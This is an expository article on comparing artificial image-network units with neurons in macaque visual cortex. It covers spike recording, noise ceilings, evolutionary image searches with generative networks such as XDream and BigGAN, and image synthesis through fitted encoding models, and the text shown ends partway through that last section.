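# Comparing artificial network units with neurons in macaque visual cortex, and what a match would show

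## What is being compared: visual neurons and network units

Researchers can compare visual neurons in a macaque monkey's brain with units in an artificial image network because each produces a number in response to a picture. A neuron's number is its firing rate, the count of electrical impulses (spikes) it emits in a short period after the picture appears. A unit's number is its activation, which a computer calculates from the pixels. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network and check how far the two sets of numbers agree. They use macaques because macaque vision is close to human vision and because they can place electrodes inside a macaque's brain, which they can rarely do in people.

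### The ventral stream

The neurons being compared are in the ventral stream, a chain of areas along the occipital and temporal lobes that supports object recognition. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus and reach the cortex at area V1. They then travel to V2, V4, and finally inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last purely visual stage. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) estimate the lag between successive areas at about 10 milliseconds. About 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye, activity across much of IT differs from image to image.

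Each neuron responds only to events in a limited part of the visual field, called its receptive field. Receptive fields are small in V1 and get larger along the stream. In three sets of IT recordings that DiCarlo and colleagues cite, the average widths were 10, 16.5 and 24.5 degrees, with a large spread around each average (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees). Neurons also respond to different features along the stream. V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles, many V4 neurons to curved pieces of an object's boundary, and IT neurons to more complicated combinations of shape, colour and texture.

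Damage to these areas shows what they are for. A lesion at the back of the stream blinds a monkey in part of its visual field, while a monkey with a lesion in IT still sees but may have trouble telling complex objects apart. This deficit is sometimes mild, and one study found none. Artificially activating IT neurons also shifts which object the monkey reports seeing.

The chain is a simplification, because every area sends connections back to earlier ones and some pathways bypass V1. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that later visual areas keep between 20% and 80% of their activity after V1 is lost. Most image networks have neither feedback connections nor such bypasses.

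### What an electrode records

Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, used a procedure typical of the field. They implanted three electrode arrays in each of two monkeys, one in V4 and two in IT. Each array was a small grid of 96 working electrodes, 0.4 millimetres apart. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot while images appeared at the centre of their gaze, each for 100 milliseconds with 100 milliseconds of grey in between. For every image, the researchers counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared, subtracted the count for a blank screen, and averaged over at least 28 presentations (usually about 50). Of the 576 electrodes, they kept the 296 that responded best to images. This gave them a table of responses to 5,760 images at 168 recording sites in IT and 128 in V4, and nearly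 all comparisons with networks start from a table like this.

A recorded response often combines the activity of several neurons. An electrode picks up any cell close enough to its tip, and most of Majaj and colleagues' sites mixed several neighbours. Such a site can look more broadly tuned than any of its neurons, which matters when pairing one network unit with one neuron. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* treats well-isolated single neurons as the gold standard, but its multi-neuron data, from fixed arrays, covered about ten times as many images per site. Newer probes ease this trade-off. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* introduced the macaque version of the Neuropixels probe in 2025. It has 4,416 contacts along a 45-millimetre shank, can record from 384 of them at once, and resolves individual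 neurons.

The choice of time window also matters. DiCarlo and colleagues argue that spike counts over about 50 milliseconds carry enough information to support recognition, and most studies use a single window. But Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that tuning (the way a neuron's response varies across images) can change within a single presentation. They recorded from face patches, small regions of IT with many face-selective cells. At first the cells were tuned to faces in the same way as to other objects, responding more strongly to more face-like pictures. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, their tuning to faces reorganised in less than 20 milliseconds, and in one patch 62% of cells clearly reversed their preferences along the main dimensions of the image space. A spike count from 70 to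 170 milliseconds would average responses from before and after this change, so it would not show the cells' tuning at either time.

### Noise, and the best score a model could get

The same neuron might fire nine spikes the first time a monkey sees a picture and six the second. A model whose only input is the picture can't predict that difference, so the highest score it could reach, called the noise ceiling, is less than perfect.

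A made-up neuron shows the arithmetic. Suppose it fires 8 spikes per image on average, and that its true long-run averages for different images have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of two spikes). That is the signal. Spike counts in visual cortex behave roughly like a Poisson process, in which the variance between repeats equals the mean, so the noise variance is about 8. Averaging over *n* presentations divides the noise by *n*:

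$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n}$$

With one presentation per image, the perfect model explains 4/(4 + 8), or 33%, of the variance. With four presentations it explains 67%, and with thirty, 94%. (*CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* applies the same formula to brain-scanner data, written in terms of a signal-to-noise ratio.) A model that explains 50% of the variance in four-presentation averages has captured three quarters of the variance the perfect model would explain, while the same 50% on thirty-presentation averages is a little over half.

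Experimenters do not know the two variances in advance, so they estimate the ceiling from the repeats. A common method is to split each image's presentations into two random halves, average each half, and correlate the two lists of averages. For the made-up neuron with four presentations, that correlation would be 0.5. This is too low because each half holds only two presentations. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), corrects for this and gives 0.67, the same figure as before. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports this calculation for macaque sites, averaged over 100 random splits, and drops every site with a result of 0.4 or below. Such cut-offs are reasonable, but they mean the published scores describe the more reliable sites, not the whole area.

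Recording time is limited, so experimenters have to divide it between showing more images and repeating them more often. For *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded responses in V1, V4 and IT to more than 25,000 natural images. They showed nearly all of them once, and 100 test images 30 times each. A model can be fitted to many noisy responses, but testing it requires cleaner ones, which can be obtained by averaging over repeats.

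### Layers and units

Most of these comparisons use convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers, each containing many units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, often replacing negative totals with zero. In a convolutional layer, units at different positions share the same weights, so the layer in effect slides one small filter across the image and records how well it fits at each position. Other layers pool neighbouring outputs. As a result, units in later layers depend on larger parts of the image, much as receptive fields grow from V1 to IT.

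In CaffeNet, a variant of the 2012 network AlexNet, each first-layer unit covers an area of 11 by 11 pixels and detects something like an edge or a patch of colour. The last layer has one unit for each label the network can give, such as "honeycomb". Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them, over a million or more labelled photographs, to make the network's labels more accurate.

As Celeghin and colleagues point out, engineers built some of the resemblance to the brain into the networks, including the sequence of stages and the receptive fields that grow from one stage to the next. The interesting similarities are the ones nobody built in, such as the edge filters that appear in the first layer during training.

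### Finding what drives a unit, and why the method fails on a brain

Given a unit deep in a network, one would like to see the image that activates it most. Feature visualisation is the standard way to produce one. Write *a*(*x*) for the unit's activation on image *x*. Start from random noise, and repeatedly change the image in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\big]$$

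The gradient ∇ₓ is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry is how much the bracketed quantity would change if that value went up slightly. The step size η controls how much the image changes at each step. *R* is a penalty on unnatural images, with strength λ; without it, the procedure tends to produce patterns that excite the unit but look like static to a person. Feature visualisation uses the same calculus as training, but changes the image instead of the network's weights. The result is a local peak, so a different starting image can lead to a different result.

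Everything here depends on the gradient, which takes little computation only because the computer has every weight. One backward pass through the network yields all the gradient's entries, of which there are 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

An experimenter can't compute a gradient for a neuron in the brain, because neither the weights nor most of the wiring is known. The experimenter can only show a picture and count spikes. In principle one could estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time. At Majaj and colleagues' pace of five images a second, a single step of optimizing the image would take more than eight hours, or nearly ten days with 28 repeats per image, and an image needs hundreds of steps. Even then, the effect of one pixel would be lost in the noise. Researchers instead either search with firing rates alone, using each batch of responses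 to choose the next images, or fit a model that predicts the neuron's responses and take gradients through the model. Much of the field's later work, including most of its arguments about evidence, stems from this difference between networks and brains.

### Searching by hand and by evolution

The problem of finding a neuron's best stimulus is much older than deep networks. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, describes how he and Torsten Wiesel first solved it for V1, in anaesthetised cats, in 1958. They had spent about a month projecting spots onto the retina with almost no response. One day they recorded from a single cell for nine hours, and it barely responded for the first three or four. Then, as they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it, the cell fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint straight shadow cast by the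 edge of the glass, not to the dot, and only when the shadow was within one narrow range of angles.

V1 cells respond strongly to bars and edges. Hubel and Wiesel distinguished simple cells, which respond to a line at one angle in one exact position, from complex cells, which respond to a line at one angle anywhere in the receptive field. A bar has few parameters (angle, position, length, width, direction of movement), so an experimenter could work through them by hand, but in later areas nobody knew what the parameters were.

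Charles Gross and colleagues began recording from single IT neurons at the end of the 1960s. *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, 1972) described a neuron that responded best to the silhouette of a hand. Desimone et al. (1984) confirmed that some IT neurons respond selectively to hands or faces, and found that they remain selective when the picture changes in size or position. These discoveries depended on someone thinking to show the neuron a hand.

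Keiji Tanaka's group made the search more systematic. They showed a neuron many objects, picked the one that made it fire most, and then simplified that object step by step, keeping each simplification only if the neuron still fired about as strongly. They took what remained, often a fairly abstract shape or a shape with a texture, to be the feature the neuron was responding to. The method still depends on which objects the experimenter starts with and which simplifications they try.

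In V1, researchers can avoid such choices by showing a neuron random flickering noise and averaging the frames that came just before its spikes, which recovers a picture of its receptive field. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, note that this method has not produced useful results in higher areas, where the responses are too nonlinear for an average to capture. Testing every possible image is also impossible, because even a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ images.

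Charles Connor's group, in work led by Yukako Yamane on IT (2008) and Eric Carlson on V4 (2011), used a genetic algorithm to search for the shapes that made a neuron fire most. They described each shape by a list of numbers, generated a random first batch, and recorded the neuron's response to each shape. They then made each new batch by randomly changing the numbers of the shapes that had evoked the most spikes. This method required no gradient and no prior guess about which shapes the neuron preferred. But it could find only shapes that the numbers could describe. If they described only smooth shapes, for example, the search could never produce fur or an eye.

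### Four meanings of "match"

Once researchers have images for the neuron and images for the unit, they tend to conclude that the two "match". That word can refer to at least four claims, and evidence for one may barely support another.

The weakest claim of a match is that a neuron and a unit have the same preferred images, meaning the images that evoke the largest responses. This claim covers only the strongest responses and leaves the rest of the tuning open. DiCarlo and colleagues show an IT neuron that responded strongly to roughly 10% of 213 objects. Several of these were almost equally effective and had no obvious feature in common, so calling any one of them the preferred object would be close to arbitrary. The lowest responses can be informative too. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that the images that drive macaque V4 neurons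 least also share recognisable structure.

A stronger claim is that the responses agree across many images, including dull ones. This agreement depends heavily on the choice of images, and a good match on one set may not carry over to another. When Shi and colleagues modeled face cells' responses as a weighted sum of network features, the weights they fitted on ordinary objects explained none of the variation in the cells' responses to faces.

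An even stronger claim is that the neuron and the unit carry out the same computation, meaning that they get from image to response by the same intermediate steps. Responses alone cannot establish this. For example, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell adds up the outputs of many simple cells whose receptive fields have the same orientation but slightly different positions. That circuit would produce the observed behaviour, but others might too. In 1981 Hubel still described the exact wiring behind orientation selectivity as unknown.

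Finally, a neuron and a unit may play the same role in behaviour, meaning that whatever reads their output uses it for the same purpose. Majaj and colleagues tested this for whole populations of neurons. They measured how well people recognised objects in a range of tests, and checked whether simple weighted sums of firing rates showed the same pattern of accuracy across those tests. On 32 tests with the object at the centre of the image, the rank correlation with human performance was 0.87 for IT, about the same as the correlation between one person's results and everyone's pooled results (0.89). For V4 it was −0.20, although V4 neurons respond vigorously to the same images. Image networks match people fairly well when researchers compare errors category by category, but Celeghin and colleagues point out that networks and people make errors on different images.

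## Finding a neuron's preferred images without a model of the neuron

To compare a neuron's preferred images with a unit's, researchers must first find the neuron's preferred images using only its spike counts. Ponce and colleagues kept the genetic algorithm that Connor's group had used, but replaced its list of shape numbers with the input to a generator, a network that turns numbers into a picture. Their method, XDream, can produce images of fur, eyes and many other things that appear in photographs.

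### One search, step by step

Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox published the generator in 2016. It turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called the latent code, into a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. To train it, they ran more than a million photographs through CaffeNet and recorded the activations of the 4,096 units in fc6, a late layer. They then adjusted the generator until it could roughly rebuild each photograph from those activations. Each number in a latent code therefore corresponds to one fc6 unit.

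A search starts with 40 codes that produce blurry grey textures. As in Majaj and colleagues' recordings, the monkey looks at a dot while images appear for 100 milliseconds each, here separated by blanks of 100 to 200 milliseconds. The images are 3 degrees wide, enough to cover the site's receptive field. Each appears once per generation, mixed with 40 fixed reference images used to check whether the site's responses are drifting for reasons other than the changing images. An image's score is the firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after it appears, minus the rate in the first 60 milliseconds.

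The algorithm then builds the next 40 codes. The ten with the highest scores pass through unchanged. The other 30 are children of two parents each, and a code's chance *p* of becoming a parent grows with its score:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{0.5\,z_i}}{\sum_j e^{0.5\,z_j}}$$

Here *z* is the score in standard deviations above or below the generation's mean. An image two standard deviations above the mean is about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average one. In recombination, a child takes three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other. Each number then has a one-in-four chance of mutating, in which case the algorithm adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75. The generator turns the new codes into images, and the cycle repeats.

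Ponce and colleagues continued each experiment for as long as the monkey was willing to look at the dot. Experiments lasted one to three hours and ran for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 presentations of synthetic images.

Neurons are noisy, so scoring each image on one presentation will sometimes rank images in the wrong order. Suppose one image drives a neuron at 60 spikes per second on average and another at 40. In a window of 130 milliseconds those rates give about 8 spikes and 5, and with Poisson noise the worse image gets the higher count about one time in five. The algorithm can tolerate such mistakes because lower-scoring images still become parents sometimes, and the ten survivors appear again in the next generation, where an image that survived on a lucky count will probably drop out.

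### What the evolved images looked like

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches at IT sites in six monkeys. Responses to the synthetic images rose reliably in 45 searches, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey, while responses to the reference images mostly stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers also compared each site's strongest response to a synthetic image with its strongest response to a natural one. The response to the synthetic image was reliably stronger in 24 searches, and the response to the natural image in one. In the other 21, the two did not differ reliably.

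They followed one neuron in posterior IT especially closely. Over the first search, its response to the synthetic images rose by about 52 spikes per second. The final images showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, round, pink and brown region with several dark spots. Searches on other days ended with similar but not identical images. Two days after the first search, the researchers showed the neuron 2,550 natural images and the best synthetic image from each generation, 10 to 12 times each. It responded more strongly to the synthetic images from late generations than to the natural images. Five of the ten best natural images showed a monkey's head and torso, which fits the brown object with a pink top.

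At another site, in a face-selective region, the search repeatedly produced a black dot on a tan background, and at one in a region that responds to places, it produced straight-edged shapes. Some images did not resemble any nameable object. At one site the evolved images looked a little like an animal-care worker whom the monkeys saw every day in a mask and gown. The site responded slightly more to photographs of that person than to the evolved images, by four spikes per second, so the search does not always find the best image.

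An evolved image is more informative about a neuron if it also predicts the neuron's responses to other pictures. To test this, the researchers compared each evolved image with a large collection of photographs, measuring similarity as the correlation between their fc6 activations in AlexNet. They picked the ten most similar photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten least similar, and showed them to the same site in the same session. They did this three or four times in each of three monkeys. The evolved images evoked the strongest responses, followed by the most similar photographs. From the most similar group to the middle group, and from the middle group to the least similar, the response fell by a median of 6 to 21 spikes per second per step, depending on the monkey. Similarity put the three groups in the right order, but this is a coarse prediction, and the test did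 not measure how well similarity ranks the photographs within a group.

Ponce and colleagues also moved, resized and rotated images to test whether a site kept the same order of preference among them. The order held better for three natural images than for three evolved ones, and they suggest that neurons are less tolerant of such changes when the stimulus is close to optimal. A simpler possible explanation is that the evolved images, which all came from the final generation, were about equally effective, so noise could easily scramble their order. The natural images came from the near, middle and far groups and evoked very different responses.

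### A network inside the search

The generator was trained to turn fc6 activations back into images, and the similarity test also used fc6 activations, so the same network layer shaped both the evolved images and the measure that linked them to photographs. The main objection to the method is that evolved images may look network-like whatever the neuron encodes, because the generator learned from a network's features and from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which CaffeNet was also trained.

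A neuron might respond to two dark spots on a pale patch and to nothing else about a face. If the generator usually produces such spots as eyes, the search will end with a face-like image, and the neuron will seem to match a network's face unit. Part of the apparent resemblance between neurons and network units would then come from the search method.

The generator leaves at least one visible trace in some evolved images, a patch with a stereotyped shape to the right of centre. Ponce and colleagues saw the same patch in the same position in some simulated searches and attributed it to a training fault known as mode collapse. They could discount the patch because it is easy to recognise, but a bias towards plausible-looking animals would be much harder to spot.

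Experimenters can check the search method independently in V1, where they can measure a neuron's preferred orientation with simple striped patterns. In a seventh monkey, Ponce and colleagues ran six searches at V1 sites and analysed the part of each evolved image that fell inside the receptive field. Its mix of orientations correlated with the site's separately measured orientation tuning at 0.59 on average, against 0.01 for shuffled data. So the search can recover a known preference. But the generator can easily make an edge at any orientation, so success with edges doesn't show that the search can isolate an unfamiliar feature in IT.

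### Testing the search on network units

Answering some questions about the search takes far more presentations than a monkey will sit through. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, therefore ran it on network units, using only each unit's activation to each image. They gave every unit 10,000 presentations, about as many as in the longest neural searches, and compared the result with the unit's activations to all 1.43 million images in an ImageNet collection. For a CaffeNet output unit that detects goldfish, the evolved image gave an activation of 72, compared with 41 for the best photograph in the whole collection and 31 for the best of 10,000 random photographs.

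The pattern held for most of the units they sampled, across four layers in each of seven networks, one of which was trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), a later account of the same work, reports two exceptions, the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the search did not reliably beat 10,000 random photographs.

An evolved image can drive a unit more strongly than every photograph and still not be the best possible image, which is unknown for most units. For a first-layer unit, the best image follows from the weights. It has full brightness wherever the weight is positive and none wherever the weight is negative. Ponce and colleagues found that the images they evolved for first-layer CaffeNet units resembled these best images.

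They also built artificial targets whose response increased as an image came closer to one chosen picture, such as a monkey's face or a Monet painting. The search recovered recognisable versions of the pictures, which shows that the generator can produce a wide variety of images and that the algorithm can find them. The test is easy in one respect, because the target's response rises with every slight improvement in the image. A selective neuron may give almost no response to most of the early images, so the algorithm would have little information about how to improve them.

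Xiao and Kreiman simulated noise by treating each activation as the mean of a Poisson process and giving the algorithm a random draw from it. They compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate a gradient by testing small changes to a code. Without noise, the genetic algorithm did slightly worse than the other two in the higher layers. Noise made all three worse, but the genetic algorithm then matched or beat the others in every layer. The simpler of the two gradient methods often failed to find a good image. Showing each image three times and averaging the responses helped only that method. For the other two, using the same number of presentations to show new images worked better, which supports the choice to show each image to the monkey only once.

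These simulations can't show how much noise would hinder the search for a particular neuron's preferred images. The signal-to-noise ratio of a Poisson process grows with the square root of the mean, and units in CaffeNet's lower layers tend to have larger activations. The simulated noise was therefore milder in some layers than in others, for reasons unrelated to the brain.

The starting images had little effect on the final activation, which typically varied by less than 10% over ten random starts. The final images differed in their pixels but had similar colours and shapes, as in the repeated searches on one neuron. Xiao and Kreiman also blended pairs of final images from different starts by averaging their codes. In the late layers, the blended image activated the unit less than either original did. A unit can therefore have several separate groups of images that activate it strongly,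 or one group whose codes form a curved shape, and a single evolved image is only one example.

Better starting images did help in the later layers. Xiao and Kreiman ranked the ImageNet photographs for each unit and started searches from the best 20, the middle 20 or the worst 20. When the starting codes were the photographs' fc6 activations, each step up in starting quality raised the final activation in CaffeNet's output layer by about 35% of the activation to the best ImageNet photograph, compared with about 4% in an early layer. The starting images would have made no difference if every search had reached the highest possible activation, so 10,000 presentations are often too few to reach it for highly selective units, and presumably for highly selective neurons.

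### Separating the neuron's contribution from the generator's

One way to measure the generator's bias is to see what it produces when no neuron guides it. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) did this in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, as part of a larger study that ran more than 250 searches in two monkeys, at sites near the border of V1 and V2, in V4 and in IT. They used the same generator as Ponce and colleagues but a different search algorithm, CMA-ES, which samples codes from a cloud around a central code. After each generation, it moves the centre towards the codes that scored best and stretches the cloud along directions that have improved scores.

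The searches took longer at sites further along the ventral stream. In the two monkeys, V1/V2 sites needed a median of 10.5 and 12 generations to reach half their maximum response, while IT sites needed 17.5 and 16.4. Rose and colleagues attributed this to more specific tuning in IT, and found that searches on AlexNet units also took longer in later layers.

They then measured how complex the evolved images were. Any image can be written as a sum of cosine wave patterns, and a simple image needs only a few of them. Their measure, the complexity ratio, is the fraction of patterns needed to capture a given percentage of an image's variation in brightness, averaged over nine percentages from 50% to 99.8%.

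For comparison, they shuffled the numbers within each evolved image's code and generated pictures from the shuffled codes. They also simulated searches toward one of these shuffled codes, which moved as far from the starting point as a real search but in an arbitrary direction. The median ratios were as follows.

| Images | Complexity ratio |
|---|---|
| Gabor patches (small striped patches used to test V1) | 0.001 |
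| First generation of each search | 0.03 |
| Evolved with neurons | 0.16 |
| Simulated searches in arbitrary directions | 0.20 |
| Evolved with AlexNet units | 0.21 |
| Shuffled codes | 0.22–0.23 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.49 |

The evolved images were much more complex than traditional stimuli and much simpler than photographs. They were also simpler than what the generator produced without a neuron guiding it, so the neurons' responses did constrain the result. Images evolved with AlexNet units came from the same generator, and AlexNet is very close to the network that shaped that generator, yet these images were more complex than the ones evolved with neurons. This counts against the objection that the generator alone determines how network-like an evolved image looks, because in that case neurons and AlexNet units should have produced equally complex images.

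Rose and colleagues found no systematic difference in complexity between areas, though one might expect it to rise from V1 to IT. They point out that the images were usually 2 to 3 degrees wide at every site, larger than the receptive fields of many V1 neurons, and that the signal at most sites combined the activity of several neurons. The ratio also covers the whole image, including parts that may have had little effect on the site, so we can't tell from this result whether individual IT neurons have more complex preferences than V1 neurons.

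Images from V1/V2 contained more black-and-white stripes, those from V4 more curves, and those from IT more features of bodies and animals. Rose and colleagues measured this by how strongly the images activated AlexNet units that they had selected for each kind of feature. For units selected for faces, the advantage of IT images fell just short of statistical significance in both monkeys. Relying on AlexNet brings back some of the circularity, but they also tried a network with a different architecture, trained to label regions of photographs. It labelled evolved images as animals more often than it did shuffled images, and as plants less often. By this network's labels, the generator's default output thus resembled plants, and the animal-like content appeared when neurons guided the search.

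### Searching two kinds of image at once

Replacing the generator tests the objection more directly. Xiao and Kreiman tried this on network units, using eight generators that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained on different layers of CaffeNet. Generators based on the middle and later layers mostly worked about equally well, and so did a version trained on photographs of places. Searching over raw pixels, without a generator, worked for units in an early layer but poorly for most others. So the exact choice of layer or training photographs matters little for how strongly one can drive a unit, although all eight generators came from one family and had learned from the same network.

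In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches at once for the neurons at a single recording site. One search used the XDream generator, which they call DeePSim, and the other used BigGAN, which produces pictures of objects that look far more like real photographs than DeePSim's do. BigGAN's code has 256 numbers. Half of them set the category, or a blend of categories, and the other half vary things like pose and viewing angle. BigGAN can produce a narrower range of images than DeePSim. When Wang and Ponce fitted both generators to random photographs, the reconstructions correlated with the originals at 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often put an object in the middle of the picture, whatever the photograph showed.

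They alternated images from the two searches so that any drift in the recording affected both equally. They analysed 154 paired searches in two monkeys and counted a search as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive generations reliably exceeded the rate in the first two generations.

| Area | Successful with DeePSim (textures) | Successful with BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
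| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The V1 result shows the risk of using a single generator. DeePSim found images that evoked strong responses at every one of these sites, but an experimenter with only BigGAN might have concluded that they had no image preferences. BigGAN's pictures are full of edges, but changing the angle of one small edge probably requires changing the whole object, which the algorithm can't easily do.

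Wang and Ponce conclude that tuning aligns increasingly with the object generator along the ventral stream, until the two generators do equally well in posterior IT. The final firing rates support this. When both searches succeeded in V4, the texture images reached 90% of the site's maximum and the object images 78%. In posterior IT, both reached 82%. The object search was also faster there, taking about 18 generations to get most of the way to its maximum, compared with 22 for the texture search. The success rates support the conclusion less clearly. From V4 to posterior IT, the rate for objects rose only from 53% to 61%, a difference that could easily be chance with this many searches. The rate for textures fell from 97% to 63%, so most of the convergence in the table after V4 comes from texture searches failing more often.

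Wang and Ponce also ran the same paired searches on units in several networks. DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer, including the final classification layer. The gap shrank in the deepest layers but didn't close, whereas it did close for neurons in posterior IT. The researchers found this difference between neurons and units only because they used two generators, since with DeePSim alone they would have found both easy to drive.

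### Did the two generators find the same feature?

If an evolved image reflects the neuron's tuning, images evolved with two different generators should contain the same feature. The final images for a site usually looked quite different overall. For one site in posterior IT, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the two images drove the site about equally well. Wang and Ponce argue that the images shared a local feature, in this case the curved edge of the bird's neck.

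The measurements also support this, but only weakly. For each search, Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of the image best predicted the site's responses. The two maps for one site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites. Some of that agreement could come from the receptive field alone, since a site responds to the same part of the screen in both searches. They also compared the final images using an adversarially robust network, one trained so that tiny, deliberately chosen image changes don't alter its output. Pairs from the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for pairs from different sites. With 154 pairs this difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about a fifth of the standard deviation, so the similarity of two images is very weak evidence of whether they came from the same site.

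An experiment that involved no search provides better evidence for local features. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, made realistic pictures of macaques and swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between individuals. Neurons in two anterior face patches responded mainly to individual features, with very little selectivity for particular combinations. Those patches lie further forward than the sites Wang and Ponce recorded from, so the result supports Wang and Ponce's interpretation but doesn't test it directly.

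If the reading is right, the overall look of an evolved image is a poor guide to what a neuron encodes. In John (2026), *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"*, Wang says that calling a neuron that responds to a cat a "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap". The same caution applies to calling a neuron a "bird neuron" because its BigGAN search ended with a bird.

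Wang and Ponce also checked whether the searches had reached a peak. They changed the final BigGAN image step by step along 10 to 20 directions in the latent space and recorded the response at each step. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After weak searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. A steady rise means that images further along that direction drive a stronger response. Successful searches therefore often end near a local peak among the images BigGAN can produce, though a generator that can produce other images might reach a higher one.

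### Early and late responses

Although the average firing rates in posterior IT were equal, the timing of the responses differed. The algorithm scored each image by the average firing rate it evoked from 50 to 200 milliseconds, so early or late spikes could raise the score. Wang and Ponce divided the response into 10-millisecond steps and found that, in posterior IT, texture images evoked more activity from 50 to 90 milliseconds and object images evoked more from 110 milliseconds onwards. In V4, texture images evoked more activity until about 110 milliseconds, after which the two were comparable.

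The change comes at about the same time as the switch in tuning that Shi and colleagues found in face cells. The two studies used different methods in different parts of IT, so they may not have measured the same process. But both suggest that some IT sites have different preferred images early and late in the response, and a search with one long time window finds a compromise between them. A unit in an ordinary feedforward network has a single activation per image, so it can't show such a change.

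### What changing the generator leaves unresolved

The two generators differ in architecture, training objective and learned features, and Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they did not isolate which of these mattered. They argue against the simplest alternative explanation, that BigGAN is harder to steer, because DeePSim would then have outperformed it in every area, and it did not in posterior IT. This rules out a disadvantage of the same size in every area, but it doesn't show that the distinction between objects and textures explains the pattern. BigGAN also has a much shorter code and tends to place one large object in the centre, which may suit large receptive fields better than small ones.

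Both generators were also trained on ImageNet, so either search would have difficulty producing a feature that is rare in those photographs. The two searches could agree even if both had missed such a feature.

A search without any trained generator would avoid the problem. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, used one alongside XDream to study network units. They showed a unit 2,500 random blobs, added the blobs together in proportion to the responses they evoked, and repeated this 100 times with new blobs on top of the result so far. For a neuron, those 250,000 presentations would take about 14 hours of continuous viewing at five images a second, and many IT neurons would hardly respond to the early blobs. Varying the generator's layers or its training objective one at a time, as Wang and Ponce recommend, is more practical for neurons.

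## Synthesising images through a fitted model of the neuron

An evolutionary search needs the monkey at every step. The alternative is to record the neuron's responses to a fixed set of images, fit an encoding model that predicts its response to any image, and search on a computer using the model. The gradient method, which fails on a brain, works on such a model. The search ends with the image that the model predicts will drive the neuron hardest, called the neuron's most exciting image. The experimenter still has to test the prediction by showing the monkey that image and counting the same neuron's spikes.

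### Fitting the model and following its gradient

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used this method to push sites in macaque V4 beyond the firing rates that ordinary images had produced. Their 2018 paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, had already described the procedure and given results for two monkeys. The 2019 data include a third monkey, according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses them.

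In the 2018 experiments, each monkey had one array of 96 electrodes in V4. The researchers kept 75 recording sites that responded consistently to images, 50 in one monkey and 25 in the other. The monkeys saw 640 greyscale images about 40 times each. Each image showed a computer-rendered object, such as a car or a chair, at a random angle on an unrelated photograph.

The researchers ran the same images through AlexNet and took the activations of its third convolutional layer, which they had previously found to predict V4 responses well. They left AlexNet's weights unchanged and fitted only a mapping from its units to each V4 site. They used half of the images to fit the mapping and the other half to test its predictions.

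There are far more units than images, so the fit has to be constrained. AlexNet's third convolutional layer computes 384 features at each of 169 positions, which makes 64,896 activations per image, and the researchers had 320 images to fit them with. One solution is to assume that a site uses the same mixture of features at every position it covers. The predicted response of site *n* to image *x* is then

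$$\hat r_n(x) = \sum_p s_n(p) \sum_k w_n(k)\,\phi_k(p,x)$$

Here φₖ(*p*, *x*) is the activation of feature *k* at position *p*, *w* is the weight of each feature, and *s* is the weight of each position. This simple form has only 553 weights per site, 384 for features and 169 for positions. Bashivan and colleagues used a variant of it.

The gradient of the predicted response is

$$\nabla_x \hat r_n(x) = \sum_p \sum_k s_n(p)\,w_n(k)\,\nabla_x\phi_k(p,x)$$

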